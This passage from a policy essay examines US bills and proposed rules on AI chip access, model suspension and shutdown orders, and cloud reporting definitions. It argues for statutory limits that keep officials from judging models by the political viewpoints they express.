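Current bills on access to chips mostly set rules based on who uses the chips and where. Besides the Remote Access Security Act, they include the Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, which would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August, lists two others. The GAIN AI Act would make exporters certify that American buyers had priority over buyers in countries such as China. The RESTRICT Act would ban sales of the most advanced chips to those countries except to approved Americans operating there. Officials can apply rules about nationality and location without reading a model's answers, but the RESTRICT Act's approval requirement could let them consider other factors.

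Bills that regulate models come closer to stating a purpose. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order for 45 days on a preliminary determination, and a final order for 90 days on a written finding. The bill thus combines a named hazard, written reasons and an expiry date for each order. If one order followed the other, though, the model could be offline for 135 days. The chatbot company that earns $100 million a month would lose

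135 ÷ 30 × $100 million = $450 million.

That gives the Secretary considerable leverage even if a court later finds the order unjustified. Ignoring the order could cost the company up to $10 million a day.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down a model or cut off particular users, including in some cases users the Homeland Security Secretary identified as a risk. After a serious incident, the Secretary could order action "proportionate" to it and would have to report to Congress. A company could petition the Secretary to reconsider, but a Secretary who had issued an order for political reasons would be unlikely to withdraw it.

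A third bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, limits purpose most explicitly, though it applies to companies rather than officials. It would let AI companies share information or jointly delay a dangerous model without breaking antitrust law, as long as their "exclusive purpose" was to reduce a security risk. Companies that used this collaboration to agree on blander political answers would lose the exemption. Congress could apply the same words to officials, but purpose is hard to prove when a real security concern and a political motive both support the same action. *TikTok v. Garland* suggests that courts would usually uphold such a measure because of the security concern.

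By contrast, Sanders's bill for a data center moratorium would require Congress to guarantee, before construction resumed, that the government would review AI products for "safety, health, privacy, and civil rights concerns" before their release. A civil rights review might check whether software that screens job applicants discriminates by race, but it might also examine what a chatbot says about affirmative action. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable policies, using access to chips to spread this broad review abroad.

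### Redrafting the 2024 cloud definition

The Commerce Department's proposal for cloud companies is a good test of how much drafting can do, because its definition of a reportable model included disinformation. Deleting the item wouldn't be enough, since the list only gave examples and an official could read disinformation back into it. A redraft would have to close the list as well:

1. *A model is reportable if it meets the technical conditions and could aid or automate one of the following: tricking people into giving up access to a computer, finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities, corrupting data, flooding a network with traffic, choosing targets for an attack, or controlling an attack remotely.*
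2. *No report, assessment, recommendation or restriction under this rule may depend on the viewpoint that a model expresses or is likely to express.*

The second sentence covers recommendations and assessments because the original proposal let officials use them to pressure a cloud company without issuing an order.

The Canadian publisher's model, trained on novels and newspapers, can't write code, but it can write a convincing email from a bank's security team that could help trick people into giving up a password. The redraft therefore leaves nearly every large language model on the list, as the Center for Democracy & Technology's objection to the "social engineering" item implies. It would mainly limit what officials could do next. They could ask the publisher about phishing, but they couldn't rate the model a greater threat for being likely to criticize NATO.

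The redraft would give up some protection against influence operations, which are organized campaigns to sway opinion in another country while hiding who is behind them. Suppose that a foreign intelligence service set up a front company and rented 5,000 American chips for 30 days to train a propaganda model. At the speed used in earlier examples, the training run would come to

5,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ operations,

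or about a twentieth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Under the original definition, the Secretary could have set a lower threshold for models trained on political material, and the department would have learned the company's name and the training dates before the first fake post appeared. The redraft rules that out.

Most influence operations would not need such a large run, however. Someone could download a model with 8 billion parameters and train it on a billion tokens of propaganda, using

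6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

One chip could finish that in about 33 hours. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover students and small businesses adapting models for ordinary purposes, and the operator could still avoid it by buying a chip. The proposal also covered only training, but a campaign does its harm when it runs the model and posts the results.

The identity checks on foreign customers would remain, so investigators who discovered a campaign could still find out who had rented the chips. Other laws already ban foreigners from spending money on American elections and require people who do political work for foreign governments to register. These laws depend on who is paying and whether they hide it, so officials can enforce them without deciding which opinions are true. The government would lose a possible early warning about a few medium-sized models,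 which seems worth accepting to keep officials from judging political speech.

### What a later Congress or a phone call can undo

A skeptic would reply that however a law is drafted, a later Congress can pass a new one, as it did with TikTok. The 1988 exemption helped stop the president from banning the app in 2020, but in 2024 Congress passed a law that didn't depend on his emergency powers, and the Supreme Court upheld it. An official can also make a threat that no statute authorizes. Hegseth's ban had no legal basis, yet it still unsettled Anthropic's customers.

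Supporters of legal limits can answer that getting around them takes time and leaves evidence. Congress passed the new TikTok law more than three and a half years after the president's first order, and the law needed majorities in both chambers, a public debate and a record that judges could examine. If a compute statute had a closed list, an official who wanted a political test would likewise have to persuade Congress to amend it. If the statute required officials to publish every order, a developer could show a judge that a demand appeared in none of them. A threat would still frighten some companies, but the official who made it would risk a lawsuit in which the plaintiff could cite a specific rule.

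The skeptic's better argument is that good limits may persuade people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. Once cloud companies have customer records, a connection to a licensing agency and the ability to cut off a developer within minutes, a later government can remove the limits and keep the system. This is a reason not to build some parts of it. For example, a government that needs only a monthly report of large training runs doesn't need chips that stop working when a certificate expires.

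Without compute controls, there would be no danger of a political compute license, but officials could still influence AI models in other ways. The White House could write neutrality terms into contracts. Hageman, who wants to let people sue officials for pressing AI companies over viewpoint, also sponsored the U.S. House bill *H.R. 5315* (2025), which would prohibit agencies from buying language models that don't follow the "unbiased AI principles". Attorneys general could write letters about rankings of presidents, and the Pentagon could call an American company a supply chain risk.

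States also regulate large developers without controlling their computing power. California, New York and Illinois have laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer can keep its model running while it contests a fine, which makes political abuse easier to resist but gives the state less power to stop a model that is about to cause a disaster.

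The United States already controls compute through its chip export rules, and because of China, few in Congress want to repeal them. But the legal limits could apply to those rules as well. Without allowing any more chips to go to China, Congress could require the Bureau of Industry and Security to publish the standard conditions it attaches to licenses, and could forbid any condition based on a model's viewpoint.
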